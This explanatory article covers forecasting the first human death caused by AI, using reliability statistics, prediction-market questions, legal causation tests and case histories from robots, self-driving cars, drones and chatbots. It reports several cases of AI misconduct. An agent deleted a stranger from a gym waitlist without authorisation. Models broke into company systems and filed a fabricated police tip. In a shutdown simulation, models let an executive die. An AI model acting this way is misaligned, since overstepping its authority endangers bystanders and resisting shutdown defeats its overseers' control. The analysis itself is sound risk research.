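# Forecasting the first human death caused by AI

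## What is being forecast, and the basic terms

A forecast of the first human death caused by AI estimates when it will happen, or the probability that it will happen before a given date. Forecasters use statistics on rare accidents, records of what AI systems have done so far, and the judgment of people who bet on such questions. In the widest useful sense, an AI-caused death is one that would not have happened, or would not have happened when it did, without the output or action of an AI system. By that definition the first one happened decades ago, so forecasters have to define the event more narrowly.

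People disagree about which deaths should count. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026) that AI already kills through the software militaries rely on for surveillance and targeting. Families have also sued chatbot companies over suicides, and The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* covers several of these cases. In the military cases people use the software to kill, while in the chatbot cases a person acts on words the software produced. A narrower question, which excludes both, is when an AI system will, without being told to, kill a person who stands in the way of its task. Such a killing would be one kind of agent-caused death, which is a death that results from an action an AI agent chose itself and that nobody instructed or authorised. The term also covers bystanders whose deaths are a side effect.

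A similar but milder event reportedly took place in Australia. A user asked an AI assistant, which combined a program called OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude model, to get them a place in a popular gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking software and, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026), deleted another person from the waitlist to move the user up. The user had not explicitly told it to cancel anyone else's place.

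Suppose somebody had asked a year earlier whether an AI agent would ever push a person aside to finish its task. Whether the gym class makes the answer yes depends on whether a place on a waitlist is enough, on the deadline, and on who decides whether the press reports are right. A forecast therefore needs an event, a date and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. Some published questions lack the rule. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable*, a question about "agentic" deaths from AI, left the list of deaths and the method of counting them "TBD". A commenter asked whether a hundred deaths from the errors of AI medical assistants would count as "agentic", or whether an AI had to blow up an office building. People can attach a probability to a question like that, but nobody can later show whether the probability was good or bad.

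### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a machine. A chatbot, by contrast, returns text to the person who asked for it. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher at IIIT-Hyderabad, gives the example of air travel in The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*. A conventional system could list the flights between Hyderabad and Bengaluru, while an agent could search for flights, compare them, pick one and book it.

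The step from one to the other is technically small. A language model that can write code can also write a request to run a particular function, and ordinary software around the model then runs it. The software returns the result to the model, which writes the next request. Developers call this software "scaffolding", and it usually includes a memory, so that the agent can use what it found in earlier steps. For a forecast of deaths, the important factor is how much the scaffolding allows the agent to do. In the same article, K. Ramarao Kanneganti, chief technology officer of Aganitha AI, distinguishes between giving an agent information, which is enough to draft an email, and giving it authority, which it needs to send one.

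By 2026 many agents have that authority. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists research, software engineering, customer service and robot control among the tasks for which developers have built them. In 2024 and 2025, developers released or substantially upgraded 24 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, a survey of available products. The agents in the index that work through a web browser run with little human intervention once started. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, and incidents of misuse and harm to users are increasing. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* describes cases from this year in which models broke into the systems of real companies, and one in which a model submitted a fabricated homicide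 tip to the Philadelphia police. Many of these happened during tests. Agents connect almost entirely to software, such as browsers, databases, booking systems and other people's servers. Robots are the obvious exception, though much software in turn controls machines or affects people.

In the definition of an agent-caused death, "chose" means that the action came out of the agent's own sequence of steps and that no human had asked for it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. That objection is fair, but it does not rule out "chose" as defined here, which requires no malice or inner life. In Vaidhyanathan's example, an agent told to cut a company's computing costs might shut down systems that the company needs, if its permissions allow it. If one of those systems kept somebody alive, the death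 would be agent-caused, even though the agent was following its instructions.

### The vocabulary of rare events

Nineteenth-century insurers estimated how often ships sank and policyholders died, and engineers later applied their methods to machines. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, sets out the terms also needed to forecast the first human death caused by AI.

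The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a light bulb that has lasted a year, it is the chance that the bulb burns out in the next month. NIST compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next. The survival probability is the chance that the event has not happened by a given date, such as the chance that a new phone's screen is still intact at New Year. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could happen. For a flat tire, someone who drives to work every day has more exposure than someone who drives only on Sundays.

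One of the handbook's worked examples, a fuel pump, illustrates all three. The pump runs for 800 hours a year, and about 30 percent of such pumps fail within five years, so the five-year survival probability is about 70 percent. Failure depends on hours of use in this model, so a pump that ran twice as long each year would have the same 30 percent chance of failing within two and a half years. The hazard rate rises with wear. A pump that still works after five years is a little over twice as likely to fail in its next hour as it was after one year. For AI agents, the equivalent of running hours is agent-hours, and the hazard rate could rise or fall as developers change the models, permissions and safeguards.

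A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply a starting estimate. For example, a builder might price a new kitchen by looking up what the last ten cost. Choosing the class is often the hardest part. The same models power chatbots and agents, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily. A forecaster who used the record of chatbots as the reference class for agents could therefore start with too low an estimate.

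In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough estimate of the event's probability. Manifold is a prediction market where users trade mostly in play money. Metaculus pools the forecasts that its users enter, without trading.

Both depend on resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the predicted event happened. Two friends who bet on a white Christmas, for example, need to agree on where the snow has to fall, how much is enough, and who decides. Questions about AI need longer rules. Under Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, a death can count if the system was controlling a vehicle, a device or a weapon, or if people followed its specific operational decision and that decision was a main cause. Diffuse effects, such as a recommender system allegedly worsening mental health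 in general, don't count unless an investigation attributes a countable number of deaths primarily to the system. Deaths from self-driving cars count towards the thousand even if the cars are safer than human drivers. The question's creator or the site's moderators decide borderline cases in good faith.

Other questions use different rules for deciding whether AI caused the harm. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* asks whether the AI system was the primary cause, and suggests thinking about this in terms of legal or moral fault. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* excludes incidents caused by the error of an operator, driver or user. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares such questions, describes two on Metaculus that require an AI system to behave unexpectedly and rule out human negligence, including a failure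 to monitor the system properly. If an agent switched off a factory's gas alarm while a technician who should have noticed was looking at his phone, and a worker died, a rule that asks only whether the AI was controlling the device could count the death, but a rule against negligence would exclude it. One commenter on the 2025 question saw no way for anything to resolve yes under the words "directly and unambiguously", and thought this outcome would reflect the person resolving the question more than the question itself.

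### Why the first event is harder than the yearly count

A transport ministry can start its forecast of next year's road deaths from last year's count, because the total comes from thousands of separate accidents and much of the random variation cancels out. If the long-run average were 2,500 deaths a year and the deaths were independent, chance alone would typically move the count by about 50, or 2 percent.

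A forecaster can know the risk of a single event exactly and still miss its date by a decade or more, because chance variation doesn't average out as it does over many events. If a machine has a constant hazard rate of one in ten per year, the average wait for its first failure is ten years. But there is a one in ten chance that the failure comes within about a year, and a one in ten chance that it takes more than 23 years.

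In practice the rate is also unknown, and it is hard to estimate without past events. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures engineers have seen, and only indirectly on how many units they have watched. According to NIST's handbook, a test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. The handbook calls it a paradox that the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove its reliability. Agents that have killed nobody could be very safe, or they could be fairly dangerous but have had little time and few opportunities to kill anyone. Most agents in the AI Agent Index are new, or new in their present form, so their record is short.

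One disputed case can also move the date of a first event by years, whereas wrongly leaving ten deaths out of a national road toll hardly affects a forecast of the total. In May 2023, Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) asked for the date of the first report that somebody had used an AI agent to do significant real-world harm. The 43 forecasters gave a median date of 5 May 2024, with the middle half of their probability between November 2023 and January 2025. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts in June 2023 and left the question unresolved, with resolution scheduled for 1 January 2027. The unresolved status alone does not show an outsider whether the harm had failed to occur or nobody had yet ruled on the candidate cases.

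### The five inputs

Any forecast of the first agent-caused death depends on five inputs: the definition, the exposure, the risk per unit of exposure, the barriers to physical harm, and the chance that somebody recognises the death as AI-caused. Many forecasters don't state these inputs, but a date or a probability implies some value for each.

A hospital version of the gym case shows what they are. Suppose an agent is asked to get its user an early operation. It finds a similar flaw in the hospital's booking software and deletes another patient from the surgical list, and that patient dies before getting a new date.

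Whether this death counts as one caused by AI depends on the definition, because the patient died of a disease and the agent only took away the treatment. NIST leaves the definition of a failure to the reliability engineer and the customer, and a forecaster likewise has to define the event before calculating anything. Exposure would be the hours that agents spend in systems where they can alter a stranger's treatment. Total agent-hours are a poor substitute, since most of them may go to work that cannot hurt anyone. The risk per unit of exposure is how often, per hour of exposure, an agent takes a dangerous step that nobody asked for.

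Most such steps would still kill no one. A clerk might notice the gap in the list, the patient might phone to ask about the date, the software might keep a backup, or the surgeon might remember the name. These are the barriers, and a forecaster needs to estimate the fraction of dangerous steps that get past all of them. The forecast multiplies its inputs, so an error in any one of them changes the result by the same factor. If that fraction is ten times too high, the expected number of deaths will also be ten times too high, even if the other inputs are accurate.

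The death must also be recognized as caused by AI, because a question on a forecasting site resolves on what people can establish. Recognition may come long after the death or never. In the Gemini case that The Decoder describes, Jonathan Gavalas's father found 2,000 pages of chat logs after his son's suicide, which the lawsuit that followed blames on the chatbot. The hospital patient's family would have no such logs, because the patient never used an agent. The death certificate would name the disease, and the record of the deletion would be in the account of a stranger whose operation went ahead.

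## Which deaths count as caused by AI

Depending on the definition, the first death caused by AI happened in 1979, happened in one of several later years, or has not happened yet. The definitions in the table run roughly from broad to narrow, although some overlap. *Death by AI*, Tuovinen's survey of fatal and near-fatal incidents, describes no death from a humanoid robot or an AI agent. Its search dates from April 2025, so the last two rows are less certain than the others.

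| What counts | Candidate first death | Date | Evidence | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An automated machine | Robert Williams, Ford plant, Michigan | January 1979 | Court decisions and a jury verdict | Whether the machine was AI |
| Driver assistance | Joshua Brown, Tesla on Autopilot, Florida | May 2016 | Federal crash investigation | How much the software contributed, and whether a death in China came first |
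| A test vehicle driving itself | Elaine Herzberg, Uber test car, Arizona | March 2018 | Federal crash investigation | Whether the software or the safety driver was to blame |
| An autonomous weapon | Unnamed fighters, Kargu-2 drone, Libya | 2020 | A UN panel's account of the fighting | Whether anyone died, and whether the drone picked its own target |
| A chatbot | A man in Belgium | 2023 | Press reports of his conversations | Whether he would have killed himself anyway |
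| A driverless taxi at fault | None established for Waymo | – | Police and company accounts of three fatal crashes | Whether a taxi's presence in a fatal crash is enough |
| A humanoid robot | None in Tuovinen's survey | – | Incident databases up to April 2025 | Whether a robot under remote control would count |
| An AI agent's own unauthorised action | None in Tuovinen's survey | – | Incident databases up to April 2025 | What counts as authorisation |

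### The candidates so far

Robert Williams, 25, died at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, when the arm of a one-ton robot that fetched parts from high storage racks struck him on the head. Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot* dates his death to 25 January 1979, while Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals gave 26 January. Accounts also differ on why he was in the rack. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) write in *Robots Are Already Killing People* that workers found the robot too slow and somebody asked Williams to climb in and help. According to Sullivan, he went up to the third level to investigate a malfunction.

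His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, and argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms and gave no warning sound. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the jury took two and a half hours to award them $10 million. Litton later paid a settlement and tried to recover the money from Ford, but the Michigan Supreme Court rejected its claim.

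A forecaster has to decide whether the machine that caused a death was intelligent, although a court can decide who pays for a faulty machine without settling that question. Tuovinen points out that industrial robots typically follow conventional programs, and a parts-fetching robot from the 1970s almost certainly did not learn from data or recognize people. Yet the survey uses Britannica's definition of AI, which covers any computer-controlled robot that performs tasks commonly associated with intelligent beings. Finding the right part on a shelf is arguably such a task. A narrower definition that ruled out these robots would exclude the deaths of Williams and of Kenji Urada, who died in a similar accident at Kawasaki Heavy Industries in 1981. The first death caused by AI would then be more than thirty years later.

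Joshua Brown died in May 2016 near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla hit the side of a truck turning across the highway. He had switched on Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed but required him to watch the road. Neither he nor the software braked. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents without deciding who is legally liable, named the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention as the probable causes. It traced his inattention to overreliance on the automation, and said Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods.

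Brown may not have been the first. In January 2016 a young driver in China, Gao Yaning, died when his Tesla hit a road sweeper, and his family argued in court that Autopilot had been on. Tesla at first said the car was too damaged for it to tell. Whether Gao's death counts as an earlier case therefore depends on what the car's damaged computer had recorded.

A person using driver assistance is still supposed to be driving. Requiring the software to do the driving moves the date of the first death to March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. NBC Bay Area noted that the car had a safety driver behind the wheel, so her death doesn't count under a stricter definition that requires no human in the vehicle.

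The evidence for the Libyan case is weaker because nobody has shown that anyone died. In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-recognized government began an offensive, with Turkish support, against General Khalifa Haftar's troops. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, wrote that Haftar's retreating troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by either combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes.

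The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. The panel also wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator, but this doesn't establish whether a Kargu-2 ever attacked a person that way. The panel based its account of the campaign on confidential military sources, UN reporting, think-tank papers, social media commentary and other material. The manufacturer denies that its drone can even strike autonomously, according to the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

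Some journalists nevertheless took the report to imply deaths. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) called it unclear whether any soldiers died, but took the UN experts to imply that some likely had. A press article excerpted in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) connects the drones to the report's line about "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces. In the report, that line refers to losses of Pantsir S-1 air-defence missile launchers, not to deaths of soldiers.

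In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, agrees that the UN report does not establish a death, and he thinks the search for a first victim is misguided. He considers the important issues to be whether the drone can tell fighters from civilians and spare people who are wounded or trying to surrender. This seems right for the law of war, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who needs to know whether the event has already happened.

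Chatbots became a candidate cause in 2023, when newspapers reported the suicide of a Belgian man who had confided in one for weeks. A chatbot cannot physically injure anyone, so a definition that includes this death has to count harm that AI causes by influencing the victim's own decision.

### Tuovinen's survey of fatal incidents

Tuovinen used three databases. The AI Incident Database held about 1,000 incidents at the time and accepts submissions from the public. The AIAAIC Repository is similar but also includes incidents that don't involve AI. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses AI to collect cases from the news. Tuovinen searched the first two for "death" and related words such as "kill" and "suicide", then added incidents that the OECD monitor had classed as deaths. The results fell into five categories: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations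 and conversational agents.

Robots made up by far the largest category, with over 50 incidents. Well over 30 of these were accidents with autonomous vehicles, mostly Teslas, and in many of them it is unclear whether Autopilot was on. Another 15 or so involved weapons or other military uses. In almost all the military cases, a human operator decided to attack. Tuovinen lists only two possible exceptions, the Kargu-2 in Libya and the Russian KUB-BLA drone in Ukraine.

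The figure of 50 is too high as a count of deaths caused by AI. Many of the robots ran without AI. Factory robots mostly follow fixed programs, surgeons steer surgical robots by remote control, and soldiers steered several of the weapons. The search also included incidents in which somebody could have died but didn't. Tuovinen notes that we can't judge how dangerous a car brand is from its number of accidents without knowing how many of its cars are on the road.

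In the other categories, the software has no physical contact with the victim. Tuovinen's essential services category covers systems that help officials and hospitals make decisions, such as a Spanish program that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence and a ranking of patients waiting for a liver. Hazardous guidance includes the deaths of people who followed directions from a navigation app. Algorithmic recommendations cover deaths by accident or suicide after the victims had allegedly seen harmful videos on TikTok or posts on Instagram. Tuovinen warns that a handful of such incidents can't prove that the algorithms caused the deaths, and that AI's role in some of the essential services is unclear.

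The "conversational agents" in the survey are companion chatbots, not AI agents. Tuovinen found two cases in which people suspected a chatbot of driving somebody to suicide. That number is out of date because the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide after Tuovinen's search, as Axios' *How AI can kill you* reports.

Tuovinen sorted all the incidents alone and calls the results tentative. Another person might have defined the categories differently, and with only one sorter there was no way to measure agreement. A bigger problem for forecasting is that the databases only include incidents in which somebody noticed the AI's role, so they would probably miss a case like the hospital example, in which an agent deletes a patient from a surgical list. The survey is therefore good evidence that deaths of many kinds have some connection to AI, but much weaker evidence that a particular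 kind has never occurred.

### Tests of causation

People can agree on the facts of a death and still disagree about its cause. Lawyers have long dealt with this problem, and their tests for causation give different results for Williams, Brown and the Kargu-2.

The broadest test is the **but-for test**, under which an AI system caused a death if the person would not have died at that time without it. An English court applied the test in the 1960s to the death of a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic. A hospital had carelessly sent him home without treatment, but this was not a but-for cause of his death because treatment would have come too late to save him.

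Williams's death clearly passes the test, since nothing else in the rack would have hit him. The death of a fighter killed by a Kargu-2 would pass too, even if artillery would have killed him an hour later, because he would have lived longer without the drone. For Brown, the answer depends on what Autopilot is compared with. In an ordinary car he would have had to steer, so he would probably have looked at the road and might have seen the truck. If he would have been just as distracted without Autopilot, removing it would not have prevented his death. A version of Autopilot that recognized the trailer and braked would have saved him in either case.

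The same difficulty arose in October 2026, when a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing a freeway on foot in Vallejo, California, at about 2:30 a.m. The driver told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026), the dashboard video shows the car travelling at about 70 miles per hour, then braking and veering left before it hits him. A second vehicle apparently hit him afterwards. Without the Tesla, he might have reached the other side. But a human driver at that speed could well have hit him too, in which case the car was a but-for cause of his death and the software was not.

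The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. Brown would not have died if the truck's owner had sent it out ten minutes later, but nobody would call the owner's timetable the cause of the crash. Courts therefore also ask whether something was a **proximate cause**, meaning that the death was a sufficiently direct and foreseeable result of it. Suppose a driver jumps a red light and injures a cyclist, and the resulting traffic jam makes a man miss his flight and take a later one, which crashes and kills him. The driver is a proximate cause of the cyclist's injuries but not of the man's death.

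By this test Williams's death counts again, because a heavy machine that moves without warning can foreseeably hit a worker in its path. Any death from the Kargu-2 would count even more clearly, because the weapon is designed to kill. Brown's case is less clear. It is foreseeable that a driver will stop watching the road if the system lets him, which is roughly why the safety board criticised the design, but the board put the truck driver and Brown himself first among the causes. A death can have several proximate causes, so a forecast question about *the* cause, or the primary one, needs a further rule to choose among them.

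**An intervening human choice** can break the causal connection between an earlier act and a death. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks it. If a shop sells a man a kitchen knife and he murders someone with it, the man caused the death, not the shop. The choice has to come after the act whose effects are in question.

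Someone sent Williams into the rack, or he decided to go, before the arm moved, and nobody made a choice between that movement and the blow. Brown's inattention did come between the software's failure to brake and the collision, but it was a lapse rather than a deliberate choice, so his death can still count under Hart and Honoré's principle. It would not count under the stricter rule in the two Metaculus questions that exclude human negligence, because Brown was supposed to be watching.

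The UN panel left open whether an operator watching a video feed approved the Kargu-2's strike or the drone flew without a data link and selected a man itself. Whether the death counts as caused by AI depends on this, because only in the first case did a human choice after launch come between the software and the death. Most chatbot suicides are harder to classify than any of these cases, because the victim acts last and people disagree about how free and informed the act of someone in a mental health crisis is.

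The fourth test, **statistical causation**, covers deaths that nobody can trace individually. Suppose 10,000 patients pass through a hospital, and 100 of them would normally die. The hospital introduces software that decides who sees a doctor first, and 110 die instead. If nothing else has changed and the difference is too large to be chance, the software caused about ten deaths, but nobody can tell which ten. If *r* is the risk of death with the software divided by the risk without it, the probability that the software caused any particular death is (*r* − 1)/*r*. Here *r* is 1.1, so the probability is about 9 percent. In a civil case, a family normally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. From statistics alone, it could do so only if the software had more than doubled the risk, so every family here could lose even though the software caused about ten of the deaths.

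The calculation assumes that the software never saves anyone. If it caused ten deaths and prevented fifteen, the total would fall from 100 to 95, even though ten people died who would otherwise have lived. An increase in the total is therefore the minimum number of deaths the software caused, and a decrease doesn't prove that it caused none.

Cars with Autopilot might have fewer fatal accidents than similar cars without it, and the software could still have caused Brown's death. A regulator can use such a comparison to decide whether to allow the system, but it can't settle whether the first death has occurred. Statistics on factory accidents would add nothing in Williams's case, because nobody doubts how he died. Statistics could help most with the Kargu-2, because no one has identified a victim. If Haftar's troops had suffered more deaths in retreats where the drones were present than in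 otherwise similar ones, this would be evidence that the drones killed somebody, even without a name or a date. Nobody is likely to get figures good enough for that comparison from a civil war.

### Deaths that still lie ahead

For driverless taxis, the date of the first death depends on whether the car must have caused the fatal crash or only been involved in it. NBC Bay Area reported that the first fatal crash involving a driverless car was in January 2025, when several vehicles, including a Waymo, collided in San Francisco. Nobody blamed the Waymo. Reyes Law, a law firm that presumably has an incentive to find fatal crashes caused by Waymos, had found no documented case, according to a May 2026 copy of its website. News coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't appear to contain one either.

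In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and less than a second later another vehicle hit him and drove off. In a statement reprinted by Boing Boing (2025), a company spokesperson said the Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. The motorcyclist would probably have lived if the Waymo hadn't been there, so it was probably a but-for cause of his death. But on the company's account, the car was driving as it should. His death therefore counts under a definition that requires only but-for causation, but not under one that also requires the taxi to be at fault.

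The other crash happened in Dallas in August 2026. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. EVWire, a trade newsletter, adds that the impact reportedly threw him about 30 feet and that the Waymo had slowed to about 5 miles per hour when he struck its left rear side. He died in hospital. If the first impact had already injured him fatally, the Waymo made no difference to whether he died. Reyes Law stresses that the details come from the police's preliminary account and Waymo's report, and that neither is a final decision about fault.

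Driverless taxis have also made mistakes that could have killed someone in other circumstances. In May 2026 a police officer waved a Waymo to a stop at an intersection. When passing traffic hid the officer from view, the car rolled forward and collided with another vehicle, according to a recall notice summarised in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. AutoSpies mentions no death. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road in Santa Monica. According to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), the company reported that the car had slowed from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and the child had minor injuries. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reported that after further incidents California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips everywhere. All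 of these cases involve one American company. Driverless taxis also operate in China, and a death there might not reach the American press.

Less is known about humanoid robots. Tuovinen discusses factory robots, surgical robots, cars and drones but no humanoids, and many companies have put humanoids to work only recently. A death involving a humanoid would be a new kind of event only if it were caused by software that chooses the robot's movements itself. If a humanoid on a fixed program crushed a worker, the accident would resemble the one at Flat Rock, except for the shape of the machine. If a person were steering the humanoid from another room, the death would belong with those from remote-controlled drones.

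Agent-caused deaths also need a clear boundary. A driverless taxi could pass for an AI agent because it pursues a task over many steps and uses a machine to do it. We count a death as agent-caused only if it results from an activity that nobody authorised, such as the deletion in the hospital example. A taxi's fatal mistake normally doesn't qualify, because the company and the passenger want the taxi to drive and it has done so badly. The Kargu-2 doesn't qualify either, however independently it picks its targets, because a commander sent it to attack. Whether the agent's software worked as its developers intended does not affect this classification.

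Chatbots also fall outside the boundary, because they only write messages. One on Meta's platform invited a 76-year-old man to New York, and he died after a fall on the way. Some of the clearest examples of AI systems letting someone die come from simulations. Axios describes a test by Anthropic in which an executive who wanted to shut down an AI model was trapped in a room without oxygen. The models could have called the emergency services, but in 60 percent of cases they let him die. The executive was fictional, so the test shows that models can behave this way under conditions researchers have arranged, but not how often agents would do so at work.

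A forecaster can therefore estimate the chance of two events that seem not to have happened yet, a death for which a driverless taxi is at fault and a death caused by an agent. The taxi death is easier to calculate because operators record how far their taxis drive and the police investigate deaths. Nobody keeps comparable records of agents' exposure. Both counts start at zero, but only provisionally. A finding against Waymo in Dallas would raise the taxi count to one, and an agent could already have caused a death without anyone knowing.

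## How a yearly risk adds up over time

Suppose that every year that begins without an agent-caused death has a 2 percent chance of bringing the first one. The chance of at least one such death is then about 64 percent over 50 years and 70 percent over 60. Adding the yearly risks would give 100 and 120 percent, which can't be right. The 2 percent rate is invented, as are all the other hazard rates for AI-caused deaths in the worked examples that follow.

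### Compounding

If the risk of a first death is 2 percent a year, the chance of no death in the first year is 98 percent, and if none occurs, the chance of no death in the second year is also 98 percent. The chance of two years without a death is therefore 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04 percent, which leaves a 3.96 percent chance of a first death within two years. Adding the two yearly risks gives 4 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts the second year's risk even in the 2 percent of cases where the first death has already happened.

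If the hazard is *h*₁ in the first year, *h*₂ in the second and so on, the cumulative probability after *n* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

The sum of the yearly risks is the average number of deaths to expect if deaths could keep happening at the same rate. At 2 percent a year for 60 years, the average is 1.2 deaths. There is still a 30 percent chance of no deaths, because the average includes possible futures with two or three. Over short periods, the sum is close to the chance of at least one death. After ten years, the sum is 20 percent and the correct figure is 18 percent.

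The hazard can also change during a year. Compounding over ever shorter intervals turns the product into an exponential:

*P*(*T*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*)

The integral is the area under the hazard curve from today until date *T*, called the cumulative hazard. The term exp(−*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*x*. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.12, and the probability of the event is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The probability reaches 50 percent when the cumulative hazard reaches ln 2 (about 0.69), however the hazard is spread over the period. A hazard rate, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. If it exceeds 1 per year, the event will probably happen within a year.

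Forecasters often give a single date, which could be the median, the mean or the most likely year. If the yearly hazard *h* is constant, the median date, by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened, is ln 2/*h* years away. For a hazard of 2 percent a year, that is about 35 years. The mean wait is 1/*h*, or 50 years, because a few very long waits raise the average. The most likely year is the first. The chance that the first death happens in that year is 2 percent, compared with only about 1 percent for the 35th year, because in half of all cases it will already have happened by then. Three forecasters who agree on the 2 percent hazard could therefore give dates almost 50 years apart.

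### When the hazard grows

A constant hazard makes little sense for agents if people use more of them every year. Suppose exposure grows by the same percentage each year and the risk per hour of exposure stays the same. The hazard then grows exponentially:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · exp(*gt*)

Here *h*₀ is today's hazard and *g* is the growth rate. A hazard that doubles every year has a *g* of ln 2. The area under the curve up to date *T* is (*h*₀/*g*)(exp(*gT*) − 1). Setting this equal to ln 2 and solving for *T* gives the median date:

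*T* = ln(1 + *g* · ln 2/*h*₀)/*g*

If the hazard starts at 2 percent a year and doubles yearly, the median is about 4.6 years away instead of 35. The cumulative probability is 3 percent after one year, 18 percent after three, 59 percent after five and 97 percent after seven. A forecaster's choice of which date to report also matters less, because the mean (4.5 years away) and the most likely moment (5.1 years away) are both close to the median.

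If today's agents were ten times safer, so that *h*₀ was 0.2 percent, the median at a constant hazard would move from 35 years to about 347. With yearly doubling, it would move only from 4.6 years to 7.9, because a doubling hazard grows tenfold in about 3.3 years. Slower growth would delay the median almost as much, to 7.4 years if the original 2 percent took two years to double. People who disagree by a factor of ten about how dangerous agents are now could therefore still forecast dates for the first death that are only a few years apart, provided they agree about how fast the hazard grows.

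This assumes that growth continues until the median date. For the safer agents, the hazard has to keep doubling for almost eight years, to about 240 times its starting level. If growth stops after three years, the starting level again matters a great deal, with the median about 6 years away for a starting hazard of 2 percent and about 45 years away for 0.2 percent. A forecaster who relies on exponential growth should have a reason to think it will last, such as a large number of hospitals and factories that plan to use agents but don't yet.

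The risk per hour of exposure could also fall. In the hospital example, a clerk might restore the deleted entry before anyone is hurt. If the hospital reports this near miss, the developer can stop its agents from deleting other people's bookings. With exposure doubling every year, the median for a 2 percent starting hazard depends on how fast such lessons reduce the risk per hour:

| Yearly fall in risk per hour | Yearly change in the hazard | Median date |
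|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles | 4.6 years |
| 30 percent | Rises by 40 percent | 7.5 years |
| 50 percent | None | 35 years |
| 60 percent | Falls by 20 percent | Never |

In the last row, the cumulative probability levels off at about 9 percent, so the event will most likely never happen. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the general rule that, for human extinction and similar catastrophes, survival is possible only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. A hazard that halves only each time the elapsed time quadruples declines too slowly, so the area grows without limit and the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

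They argue that the hazard might rise and then fall fast enough, because richer societies have more reason to pay for safety. The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert this kind of optimism without defending it. He also criticized an earlier version of their model, but they think the current version withstands his criticism. The risk per hour from agents also might not fall, because firms can learn only from near misses that somebody notices and reports, and more capable agents may make new kinds of mistakes.

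In the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of AI capability by about 0.36. If the same factor applied every year to deaths caused by AI agents, the risk would fall even if exposure doubled each year. But the model covers catastrophic loss of control over AI, and the factor comes from a scenario fitted to people's judgments. According to Gan, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces such a hazard.

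*Agreements Have a Clock* also shows that when the hazard grows quickly, a catastrophe can still be likely after an early period without one. Its baseline scenario has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, with three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. The probability that the catastrophe happens before those months is only about 29 percent. If it hasn't happened by then, the chance that it happens in those months is about 65 percent.

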